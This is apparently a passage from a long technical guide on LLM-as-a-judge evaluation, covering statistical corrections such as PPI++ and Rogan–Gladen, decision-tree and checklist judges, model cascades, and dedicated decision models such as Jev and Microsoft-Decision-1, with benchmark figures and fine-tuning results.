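$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

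where $\bar{Y}$ is the human rate on the labelled answers, and the other two terms are the judge's rates on all the answers and on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the verdicts count. At 0, the estimate uses only human labels, and at 1, it is the original form of the method.

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers as faulty. In a random sample of 200, people find 8.5% faulty and the judge flags 13%. The sample seems to contain slightly more faults than the whole set, so the estimate should be lower than 8.5%. Weighting the difference between the judge's two rates by 0.6 gives an estimate of 8.5 + 0.6 × (12 − 13) = 7.9%.

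The best weight is larger when the judge agrees more closely with people. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the best weight is about 0.6. With 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from this judge, the interval shrinks to about ±2.8 points, which would take nearly 400 human labels without the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

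A judge that agrees less with people saves fewer human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. If the two outcomes are equally common, even unlimited verdicts from such a judge would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 13%. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and using only the verdicts for which it predicts agreement.

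In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) tested the approach on product search by estimating how many of the top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 300 more queries lowered it to 3.45, about the same as labelling 50 queries by hand. With verdicts on 60,000 extra queries, it was 4.45 again. More verdicts should not make a well-weighted estimate worse, so the weighting or chance variation between samples may be responsible. They later used 100 labelled queries and about 8,400 others to choose between versions of a live search system, and a test with real users confirmed the choice.

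### When error rates do not carry over

The two methods rest on different assumptions. PPI++ needs labelled answers that represent the whole set. Suppose a developer labels equal numbers of faulty and sound answers. People find 50% of this sample faulty and the judge flags 45%, so the original form of the method adds 5 points to the judge's raw rate of 12% and returns 17%, when the true rate is 8.75%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people label. Labels therefore need further correction if a program sent those cases to a person because the judge was unsure.

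The Rogan–Gladen correction still works with the balanced sample, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether they can be measured once and reused for every model the judge evaluates. It used answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

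| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction increased the raw error and ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence, because the judge's errors differed too much between the two models. Fiedler measures the judge's quality by Youden's $J$ (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the correction divides by $J$, a small $J$ also magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident mistake,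 but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

PPI++ avoids dividing by $J$. When the judge is poor, the best weight on its verdicts approaches zero, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, though its interval for biology still did not contain the true difference.

Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero, as in biology, is a clear reason not to share error rates between models. Sharing can still mislead when the interval includes zero, as in maths, where the shared correction found a difference between two models that were practically equal.

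## Branched workflows built from constrained decisions

A program can use one constrained verdict to decide what to ask next. Because the answer comes from a known list, ordinary code can attach an action to every label, such as asking another question, returning a result or calling a different model. The program can then split a judgment that is too broad for one question into several narrow questions.

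### A tree for the library example

The label "unsupported" covers two different faults. The passage may contradict the answer, or it may not mention the subject, in which case the program might only need to find another document. Three yes-or-no questions separate these cases:

```python
if ask("Does the answer make a factual claim?") == "no":
    result = "nothing to check"
elif ask("Does the passage address the claim?") == "no":
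    result = "not addressed"
elif ask("Does the passage agree with the claim?") == "no":
    result = "contradicted"
else:
    result = "supported"
```

Here `ask` stands for a call to the model that can return only "yes" or "no". For the answer "The library has stood on Mill Street since 1931", the correct replies are "yes", "yes" and "no", so the result is "contradicted". If the answer were "Happy to help!", the program would stop after one call.

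This structure is a decision tree. Each question is a node, and each label is a branch to another question or to a result. If several branches lead to the same later question, the structure is a directed acyclic graph, in which no path returns to a node it has already passed.

The tree is designed for an answer that makes one claim. If the passage supports one claim and contradicts another, the third question has no single correct reply. The program would first have to list the claims and then run the last two questions on each.

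### Software for branching

The Guidance tutorial contains a small branch of this kind. The model must choose between "SEARCH" and "RESPOND", and an ordinary `if` statement then either returns a fixed reply or has the model write an answer.

*SGLang* (2023), the paper that introduced the serving program, describes a larger example in which a program has a model judge an essay about an image. The program first has the model decide whether the essay is related to the image, and stops if the answer is "no". Otherwise it copies the prompt three times and has the model assess clarity, originality and evidence in parallel. It then merges the assessments, has the model write a summary and a letter grade, and enforces a JSON format for the final output. The three copies share the image and the essay, so the serving program computes the model's intermediate results for that part once and reuses them.

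DeepEval, an evaluation library, offers decision graphs as a ready-made metric. Its documentation page, *DAG (Deep Acyclic Graph)*, describes a judge that scores a document's headings. One node extracts the headings, and the next checks whether all the required ones are present. If any are missing, the score is 0. Otherwise, a third node classifies their order as correct, partly correct or incorrect, for a score of 10, 5 or 0.

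A path can also end in another metric, such as a grade from G-Eval, so a program can check a strict rule first and grade quality only for answers that pass. DeepEval recommends graphs for explicit rules and a single G-Eval grade for qualities that are hard to break into rules. The graph fixes the score for each combination of labels, but a model still chooses the labels, so the score can change between runs.

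### Sequential questions, parallel questions and checklists

Asking questions one after another avoids unnecessary calls and lets later prompts include earlier answers, but the delays add up. A program can instead ask all the questions at once and then apply the rules to the replies. This wastes some calls, since a reply about whether the passage agrees with the claim means nothing if the passage doesn't address it. But the whole judgment takes only about as long as the slowest call.

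Asking questions in parallel adds little time when the model can process the shared input once. Tang and Zheng cite a test on contracts in which requesting 17 labels at once instead of one raised Jev's median response time from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev advises developers to split broad questions into parallel ones. To rate a startup pitch, a program would request separate scores for market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, and combine them with a formula. The developer can then change the weight of one factor without rewriting a prompt.

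Separate questions also protect against the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the grades on the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had general models grade texts both with one request per criterion and with the whole rubric in a single request. The single request cost about 45% less for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 18% less for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their main conclusions about the judges were the same with either method.

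A checklist is the simplest way to combine parallel answers. If $v_i$ is 1 when a text meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Unlike a tree, a checklist lets strengths make up for a serious fault. Suppose a checklist gives equal weight to whether an answer is supported, clear, polite and complete. An unsupported answer that meets the other three criteria scores 0.75. A tree that checks support first would fail it immediately. A developer can combine the two by adding up the other three criteria only if the answer is supported.

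### Comparison with a single overall question

Consistency is the clearest measured benefit of splitting a judgment. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judge models each rate the same answers ten times. Even the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, first had judges score answers on a few abstract qualities. It then replaced these with a checklist for each question, fixed before grading began. The Spearman correlation between judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82, probably because all the judges were now assessing the same things. The benchmark has not yet compared these scores with experts' grades, so the judges could be agreeing on wrong scores.

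Criteria also seem to work better with two labels than with three. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents with 2,593 criteria, agreement between judges and people, measured by macro-F1, was between 0.72 and 0.76 with the labels "met" and "not met", and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels. Part of that difference arises because matching one of three labels is harder than matching one of two. *OpenBioRQ* kept a middle label worth half a point and still had high agreement between judges.

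None of these experiments tested whether several narrow questions give more accurate results than one broad question. The rubrics that Guo and colleagues built from Jev's answers usually did worse than the best single question. That comparison is demanding, because a developer may not know in advance which question is best, but it shows that a longer procedure can be worse. Errors can accumulate along the path, and turning every answer into a plain yes or no discards the model's uncertainty.

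### How errors accumulate

If a path has $k$ questions, each answered correctly with probability $a$, and the errors are independent, all the answers are correct with probability $a^k$. At 95% accuracy per question, this is about 81% for four questions and 60% for ten. To get all four right 95% of the time, the judge would need to be about 98.7% accurate on each.

Errors on the same input are rarely independent. A judge that answers each of four questions with 95% accuracy completes 95% of paths correctly if all its mistakes fall on the same difficult cases, and 80% if they never coincide. Assuming independence gives about 81%, which is close to the worst case.

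Some errors also don't affect the outcome. If the program needs only a pass or a fail, mistaking "not addressed" for "contradicted" doesn't change the result, since both fail. A checklist score is even less sensitive to individual errors. With 20 equally weighted criteria and 95% accuracy on each, all the answers are correct only 36% of the time, but a single wrong answer changes the score by only 0.05.

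*Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a real decision-tree procedure both question by question and end to end. The clinical procedure tracks how children with autism communicate. A trained coder watches six minutes of play and conversation, then answers linked yes-or-no questions that lead to a score from 0 to 5. The questions form two trees, one for verbal exchanges on a topic and one for echoed or stereotyped speech.

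Language models answered each question from transcripts of 326 such segments, without seeing the earlier answers. For each question, the software took the majority answer from five runs. A result counted as correct only if the model answered every question on the coder's path correctly. The best balanced accuracy (here the share of cases the model got right at each end point, averaged over all end points) was 33.6% for verbal exchanges, where guessing would give 14.3%, and 26.3% for echoed speech, where guessing would give 16.7%.

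The table shows the results for each question with Gemma 4 12B, the strongest model overall. For a single yes-or-no question, guessing gives 50%.

| Question | Verbal exchanges: segments | Verbal exchanges: balanced accuracy | Echoed speech: segments | Echoed speech: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 | 84.2% | 326 | 55.3% |
| 2 | 303 | 50.5% | 115 | 57.2% |
| 3 | 22 | 44.4% | 69 | 49.1% |
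| 4 | 281 | 52.0% | 41 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 219 | 66.7% | 34 | 73.5% |
| 6 | 128 | 66.7% | – | – |

The low final accuracy comes more from a few questions that the model could hardly answer than from many small errors. On verbal exchanges, the model's accuracy was close to chance on the second and fourth questions, and most segments reached them. The third question was whether the child had answered at least two linked questions on one topic. The model answered "no" in 21 of 22 cases and missed every true "yes". In one missed case, a child chose door "number one" and the examiner asked where number one was, but the model treated this as a new exchange.

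Some errors began in the speech recognition software, before the first question. It transcribed "A cookie!" as "I'm cookie", which the model treated as an unusual way of speaking about oneself. The strict scoring also exaggerates the problem slightly, because it counts confusing two end points of the verbal tree as an error even though both give the same score. Developers can find which question to rewrite by measuring each one separately, but not from the final score alone.

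Accumulated errors matter more when each decision triggers an action, because later questions then depend on what the program has already done. Tang and Zheng therefore consider per-step accuracy a weak predictor of whether such a system completes its task.

### Hard and weighted branches

A hard branch follows the most likely label and ignores the others. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.55 that the passage addresses the claim and, if it does, a probability of 0.60 that it agrees with the claim. Only "supported" counts as a pass.

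| Path | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed, agrees | 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 | Pass |
| Addressed, disagrees | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 | Fail |
| Not addressed | 0.45 | Fail |

A program with hard branches follows "yes" twice and returns a pass, although the probability of a fail is 0.22 + 0.45 = 0.67. Greedy decoding made the same kind of mistake in the film example.

A weighted branch keeps all the paths and adds up the probabilities of those with the same outcome. If a path consists of the answers $b_1, \ldots, b_k$, the probability of outcome $r$ is

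$$P(r \mid x) = \sum_{\text{paths to } r} \; \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(b_j \mid x, b_1, \ldots, b_{j-1})$$

The same method works for scores. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, the hard path returns 1 but the weighted score is 0.33. For a checklist, the program can add the probability that each criterion is met instead of adding yes-or-no labels. The total is the expected number of criteria met, even if the criteria depend on one another.

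Weighting requires answers to questions that a hard path would skip. The library tree has only three questions, but a full tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions has 1,023, and a hard path uses only ten of them. A program can avoid most of the model calls by dropping unlikely branches. Skipping a branch with a probability of 0.03 adds an error of at most 0.03 to the probability of any outcome.

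For the formula to be valid, the third question should ask whether the passage agrees with the claim, given that it addresses the claim. Otherwise, its probability already includes some doubt about the second question. The probabilities also need to be calibrated. An overconfident judge might return 0.98 where 0.55 was justified, which would make the weighted result almost the same as the hard one.

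DeepEval uses hard branches even when Jev makes the decisions and supplies probabilities. A yes-or-no node counts as "yes" if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. This matters little when most answers are clear, but a long graph with many uncertain answers can return a result that is unlikely according to the judge's own probabilities.

### Escalation as a branch on confidence

Escalation means branching on the judge's confidence instead of its label. When the workflow sends doubtful cases to a stronger model, engineers call the chain of models a cascade.

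*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that chooses the better of two answers. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the program averaged Jev's probabilities. If the winner's average was at least 0.9, the program accepted the verdict; otherwise, it sent the pair to GPT-6 Astra. The threshold came from 96 separate pairs and wasn't adjusted afterwards.

On 510 test pairs, the cascade was right 92.5% of the time and GPT-6 alone 93.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The cascade cost 57% as much as GPT-6 alone. When Li and colleagues extended the test to 1,610 pairs, the cascade scored 93.4% and GPT-6 92.5%, and the cascade cost 41% as much. Its relative cost fell mainly because the share of pairs from RewardBench, which are easier for Jev, rose from 47% to 83%.

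They also ran the cascade live on two new sets of pairs, choosing a threshold for each from 100 labelled pairs. The table shows the results for the larger test and the live run.

| Pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 67% |
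| Live: PPE correctness (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69% |
| Live: JudgeBench, Claude split (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91% |

Across both live sets, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% at 76% of the cost. The saving shrinks as the task gets harder for the first judge. On the last set, the program had to send nearly nine in ten pairs to GPT-6 to keep the same accuracy.

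Jev's confidence was useful but far from perfect for choosing which cases to send to GPT-6. In an earlier simulation on 990 judgments, the program sent 34% to GPT-6. Accuracy was 91.3% when the program chose by confidence and would have been 88.1% if it had chosen at random. Sending Jev's actual errors first would have raised accuracy to 94.4%, but that requires knowing the right answers.

Using confidence to decide which cases need a second judge fails most clearly when something misleads the first judge without lowering its confidence. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately, 7.9% of Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% on easy pairs. The program never sends these high-confidence errors to the second judge.

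A fixed threshold can also fail with a different second judge. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same selection rule gave a threshold of 0.7. The program then sent only 28.5% of the JudgeBench pairs to the second judge and was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

The same branch can send a record to a human reviewer. Tang and Zheng describe a study of crash reports in which people needed to review only 0.8% of the flagged records to reach 90% precision across all variables together, but up to 72% for some individual variables.

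### Why the two judges must make different mistakes

A cascade and its second judge can differ only on cases where the program accepts the first judge's verdict. Their difference in accuracy is therefore

$$P(\text{accepted, only first right}) - P(\text{accepted, only second right})$$

where the first term is the share of all cases that the program accepts and only the first judge gets right, and the second term is the reverse. If the two judges give the same verdicts on the accepted cases, including the same wrong ones, both terms are zero. The cascade then saves money without changing the accuracy.

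Suppose the first judge is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the second on 930. If the first judge is also wrong on all 70 cases that the second gets wrong, no rule for choosing between them can be right more than 930 times. If they share only 20 errors, a perfect rule would be right 980 times. A real program can only use the confidence to choose, so it would get at most some of those 50 extra cases right.

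On the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs, Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24, and both were wrong on 15 pairs. Sending the doubtful pairs to GPT-6 helps so much because it corrects 60 of Jev's errors. Jev corrects only nine of GPT-6's, so even always selecting the correct model when the two disagree would raise accuracy only from GPT-6's 93.1% to 95.7%.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges' errors overlapped much more when the judges graded texts against rubrics. They compared Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets with graded criteria. The other three judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%).

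We would expect even unrelated judges to agree sometimes, for example if they all tend to grade too low. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated this agreement at 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors, so paying for a stronger second judge didn't solve the problem.

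As a result, cascades that started with Jev improved accuracy very little. Rao and Callison-Burch replayed them on the recorded verdicts of all nine sets, including two with yes-or-no criteria. They chose each threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. The largest gain over the best single judge was 1.5 points, and on six sets the cascade did worse than that judge. But on seven sets, a cascade matched the best general model at less than half the cost.

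Some of the shared errors may not be errors. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about, so another reader might have accepted the judges' answer. All the judges also tended to give lower grades than people did on most sets, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. A second model given the same criteria would repeat such a mistake, but clearer criteria could correct it in both models.

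The two studies are therefore consistent. JudgeBench tests objective correctness, where GPT-6 could solve problems that Jev got wrong, and Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.745. On the seven graded rubric sets, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.70 on six and at chance on the seventh. The second judges on those sets were also weak in the same places as the first.

Before building a cascade, a developer can run both judges on the same labelled cases and count how often only the first is right, only the second is right, and both are wrong. If the second judge is usually wrong where the first is wrong, adding it will help little, and it may be better to spend the money on rewriting the question or sending those cases to a person.

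## Models built only to return decisions

The cascades above use Jev, a decision model, as a cheap first judge. A general model with a constraint and a readout can also return a probability for each option, so a developer has to find out whether a decision model performs better.

### What goes into Jev and what comes out

A request to Jev contains a state, which can be any text or structured data, and one or more questions about it. There are three types of question. A "choice" asks for one of several options, a "score" for a level on an ordered scale, and a "noul" for a yes or no.

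Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a third-party site, shows a request about a support ticket. The customer's payouts keep failing, and two contractors need their money by Friday. Jev answered four questions in one call:

| Question | Type | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle the ticket? | Choice of four | Billing | 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | Yes | 0.89 |
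| How frustrated is the customer? | Score with four levels | Frustrated | 0.66 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | No | 0.93 |

For the third question, Jev also returned an expected level of 2.34. If "Calm" counts as 0 and "Angry" as 3, nearly all of the remaining 0.34 probability must have been on "Angry". Jev answered all four questions in 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to answer them in ordinary text.

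TypeSafe's founder describes the company's model, Jev, in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026). TypeSafe charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a million decisions on inputs of 1,000 tokens each would cost 42 dollars. Almeida concedes that the company can't prove this price isn't subsidised. He gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and claims that Jev matches existing language models on quick decisions while running 40 to 200 times faster. The speed comparison is with frontier models that take 3 seconds or more. In the ticket example, Jev was only about three times as fast as the general model, which was itself a fast one.

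Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true only in the sense that Jev can't return an option outside the list, though it can still pick the wrong option from the list.

TypeSafe has not published Jev's weights, architecture or training data. It calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions but has not disclosed the reward. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks. TypeSafe's own tests compare Jev's answers with the average answer of two frontier models, which measures agreement with those models rather than correctness. Its software for comparing Jev with language models has those models write out their probabilities. Written probabilities usually rank answers less reliably than token probabilities do, so the comparison may favor Jev.

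Outside researchers found that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and never returned a zero in 2.4 million answers, neither of which the launch post mentions. A program looking for a one-in-a-thousand fault therefore can't tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

### The first 28 papers

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026. Of these, 22 tested Jev, five built open or alternative decision models, and one analysed public software projects that use Jev.

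Papers on these models have not shown that the special readout is more accurate than ordinary label probabilities. Of the 27 papers that tested a model, 21 could not have shown this because they made no comparison with label probabilities from an ordinary language model, and it was unclear whether one other did. The remaining five found little or no difference. In one of them, Yu and Yao trained the same vision-language model with a dedicated output layer for decisions and with its normal output layer, and both versions had an average accuracy of 0.761. In another, reading the probabilities of the option letters gave the same answers as letting the model write, except where the written answer was invalid.

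Jev did well on easy tasks and fell behind on hard ones. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was 1.3 points less accurate on RewardBench, 14.6 points less on JudgeBench and 19.8 points less on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. On social science annotation tasks, it trailed the best of 19 language models by a median of 11.6 points of macro-F1. Papers that reported equal performance had often used tests on which nearly every strong model was close to perfect. A likely reason for the gaps is that Jev cannot write out intermediate steps, which JudgeBench's technical questions often require.

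Jev's decisions also depended on irrelevant context. In one experiment, researchers added text optimised to mislead the model without changing the correct answer. This changed 61.4% of the decisions Jev had first got right, while a neutral addition changed 2.2%. A judge that reads text written by the model it evaluates is exposed to this kind of attack.

The savings are much clearer. Most studies measured median response times between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several reported fees tens to hundreds of times lower than frontier models' fees. But the price comparison depends on the workload. One research group found Jev about 70% cheaper than a DeepSeek model in one study and 1.7 times as expensive per call in another. Some of the speed may come from processing a shared input once for many questions, which a server can do for a general model too.

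In the annotation study, Jev's calibration was better than that of most language models' written confidence, but fitting a single temperature made some cheap models better calibrated than Jev.

The review covers only the first nine days after Jev's release, and nearly all the tests used the same version of the model. Twelve of the 27 papers reported neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. Tang and Zheng call their review an early map of the evidence rather than a settled assessment.

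### Services from Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft released its own decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, on 9 October 2026. Srivastava (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, explains that Microsoft further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight general model, to score options in a single pass. Microsoft claims that the model had the highest accuracy in its own comparison on 36 benchmarks and was 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol. According to the announcement, it was also 4.5 times faster than the runner-up, Quyet-1.0-Large. Four days later, Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reported that it was 2.5 times faster than a different runner-up, H2O-Lightning-4B, and noted little independent validation.

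The Korean forum post *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시 (입력 1M 토큰당 $0.042)* (2026) gives Microsoft's own averages as 83.5% for Decision-1 and 82.3% for Jev. Jev ranked above Decision-1 on JevBench, an independent public leaderboard that scores both accuracy and calibration. On 10 October, Jev had 77.1 points, OpenAI's decision service had 73.5 and Decision-1 had 70.8.

In November, Kim and Qardahji (2026) published *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, a more detailed test for Microsoft's development platform. They ran Decision-1 and 12 general models as judges on the same labelled checks. Decision-1 took a median of 0.59 seconds per call, compared with 2.1 to 9.0 seconds for the others, and cost $0.12 per 1,000 calls, compared with $0.70 to $34. Decision-1 changed its verdict on 1.8% of the 942 checks they ran twice, about half as often as GPT-5.5,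 the most consistent of the three general judges they reran.

Decision-1's weakness was accuracy. At the default threshold of 0.75, it caught 78% of the failing responses and passed 70% of the good ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 only traded one kind of error for the other: it caught 69% and passed 79%, and the average of the two rates stayed at 74%. Four general judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.5, passed about as many good responses as Decision-1 did at 0.5 but caught 75% to 78% of the failing ones.

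Kim and Qardahji also warn that the probability is not the chance that a verdict is right. Verdicts whose probability was within 0.15 of the default threshold were right 51% of the time, and the rest were right 74% of the time.

Microsoft (2026) released a successor, Decision-1.1, on 18 November. It is based on a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, accepts images and, according to the company, runs more than twice as fast. Microsoft reports an average accuracy of 78.8% on 102 benchmarks. This is lower than the earlier 83.5%, but the two averages come from different sets of tests.

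OpenAI instead sold a general model as a decision service. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the service uses GPT-6 Luna and answers up to ten times faster than the same model through OpenAI's usual interface. Willison (2026), in *Release*, found the interface very similar to Jev's, with the same three types of question. The service cost 10 cents per million input tokens, more than twice Jev's price, but it also accepted images. Given a photograph of pelicans and the question "Does this image contain any mammals?", it returned a probability of 0.0.

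### An untrained model as a decision model

Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, tested how well an ordinary open model makes decisions without extra training. The prompt gives the state and lists the options with numbers in brackets, `[1]`, `[2]` and so on. The software starts the model's reply with `Best answer: [`, so choosing option 12 means continuing with `12]`. The software adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option's continuation, then applies a softmax to the totals to get the option probabilities. This is the total-likelihood readout, applied to numbers instead of label names.

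The closing bracket keeps option 1 separate from options 10 to 19. Suppose there are 12 options, the model splits numbers into digits, and after the opening bracket "1" has a probability of 0.60 and "7" has 0.35. After "1", the closing bracket has a probability of 0.30 and "2" has 0.65. After "7", the closing bracket is nearly certain.

| Option | Probability of the ending | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
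| 12 | 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.20 |

A readout that looked only at the first digit would have chosen option 1.

All the possible endings are fixed in advance, so the software can score them in parallel. The model reads the prompt once, and even a list of more than 150 options needs at most three short steps after that. Single-letter labels can cover only 26 options. Some other systems put each option in a separate prompt, which takes one pass per option and doesn't let the model compare them. A separate-prompt system built on the same model scored about 5 points lower on JevBench, because judging which option is closest, or whether none fits, requires seeing the whole list.

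On JevBench's 231 public questions, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B was right on 81.4%, and it was equally accurate when it wrote its answer. SemIf, an open system that reads option letters from the same unmodified model, scored 80.5%, and reflex 4B, which its developer fine-tuned from that model, scored 79.7%. These differences of two and four questions are too small to rank the systems. On seven larger benchmarks, using bracketed numbers gave a clearer lead over SemIf, averaging 78.6% compared with 75.4%. Li and Wagle estimate that running the model costs 4.6 cents per million tokens, close to Jev's price.

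The model's thinking mode made a much larger difference. When Li and Wagle let the same untrained model reason within a fixed token budget before deciding, its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 94.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, scored 94.4% with written answers. On these questions, then, the small model's errors had come mostly from deciding without first working out the answer. The extra tokens take time and money, so a program would normally use this mode only for doubtful cases.

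The method needs a reasonably capable model. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 56.7% on JevBench and 22.2% on Banking77.

### What fine-tuning adds and damages

Li and Wagle then trained both models on three mixtures of public data with human labels. The first contained only intent classification, the task of recognising what a user wants. The second added reasoning questions, and the third also added long texts. The table shows the scores before training and the changes after it, in percentage points except for the ECE.

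| Model and training data | Banking77 | MMLU | JevBench | ECE on JevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 69.0% | 77.1% | 81.4% | 0.057 |
| Intents | +7.7 | −4.0 | −6.5 | +0.077 |
| Intents and reasoning | +4.9 | +0.8 | −4.3 | +0.037 |
| Intents, reasoning and long texts | +6.2 | +0.2 | −1.3 | +0.013 |
| 0.6B, untrained | 22.2% | 46.8% | 56.7% | 0.278 |
| Intents | +41.8 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −0.074 |
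| Intents and reasoning | +37.1 | +0.9 | +2.2 | −0.190 |
| Intents, reasoning and long texts | +38.3 | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.160 |

Training only on intent data made both models better at classifying intents but worse on the broader tests. A wider mixture removed most of that decline. The smaller model improved far more on Banking77 than the larger one and also became better calibrated, while the larger model became slightly worse calibrated with every mixture.

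Fine-tuning can also damage the model's ordinary writing. The training loss depends only on how the model divides probability among the permitted tokens, so nothing stops the legal mass from collapsing. Li and Wagle therefore add a penalty for departing from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

Here $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct option under the probability-tree readout, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The anchor term uses KL divergence to measure changes in the legal mass, in the relative probabilities of the tokens that aren't permitted, and in the next-token probabilities at the start of the reply and just after the closing bracket.

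The best version of the 4B model without thinking combined this penalty with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. It scored 84.0% on JevBench, answering six more questions correctly than the untrained model, and 75.4% on Banking77. Li and Wagle call these results exploratory because the gain on JevBench could be due to chance and they had revised their training data after studying errors on JevBench.

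In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) report much larger gains. They read the probabilities of option letters and tested the models on OpenDecisions, a new set of 2,352 questions modelled on JevBench. Their Capability score averages a calibration score and an accuracy score corrected for guessing, in which 90% accuracy on yes-or-no questions counts as 80. Without training, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 and Jev scored 80.1. Gemma scored 80.5 when the options were labelled with bracketed numbers instead of letters.

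After LoRA training on 261,561 decisions, Gemma reached 89.0, which was 8.9 ± 2.3 points ahead of Jev. Three other models, including the Qwen3.5-4B that Li and Wagle had used, gained between 7.8 and 15.7 points. Geuter and colleagues used supervised training without reinforcement learning. Much of the data included probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B had produced after reasoning about each question, so the training may have given models that answer at once some of the benefit of reasoning. Training only the output layer had little or no effect, which agrees with the earlier finding that a dedicated readout adds nothing by itself.

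The trained models' lead over Jev may be smaller on other tasks. The program that generated a quarter of OpenDecisions also generated about 28,000 of the training questions, though with different random seeds. On seven public datasets, the trained models were only comparable to Jev in accuracy and calibration.

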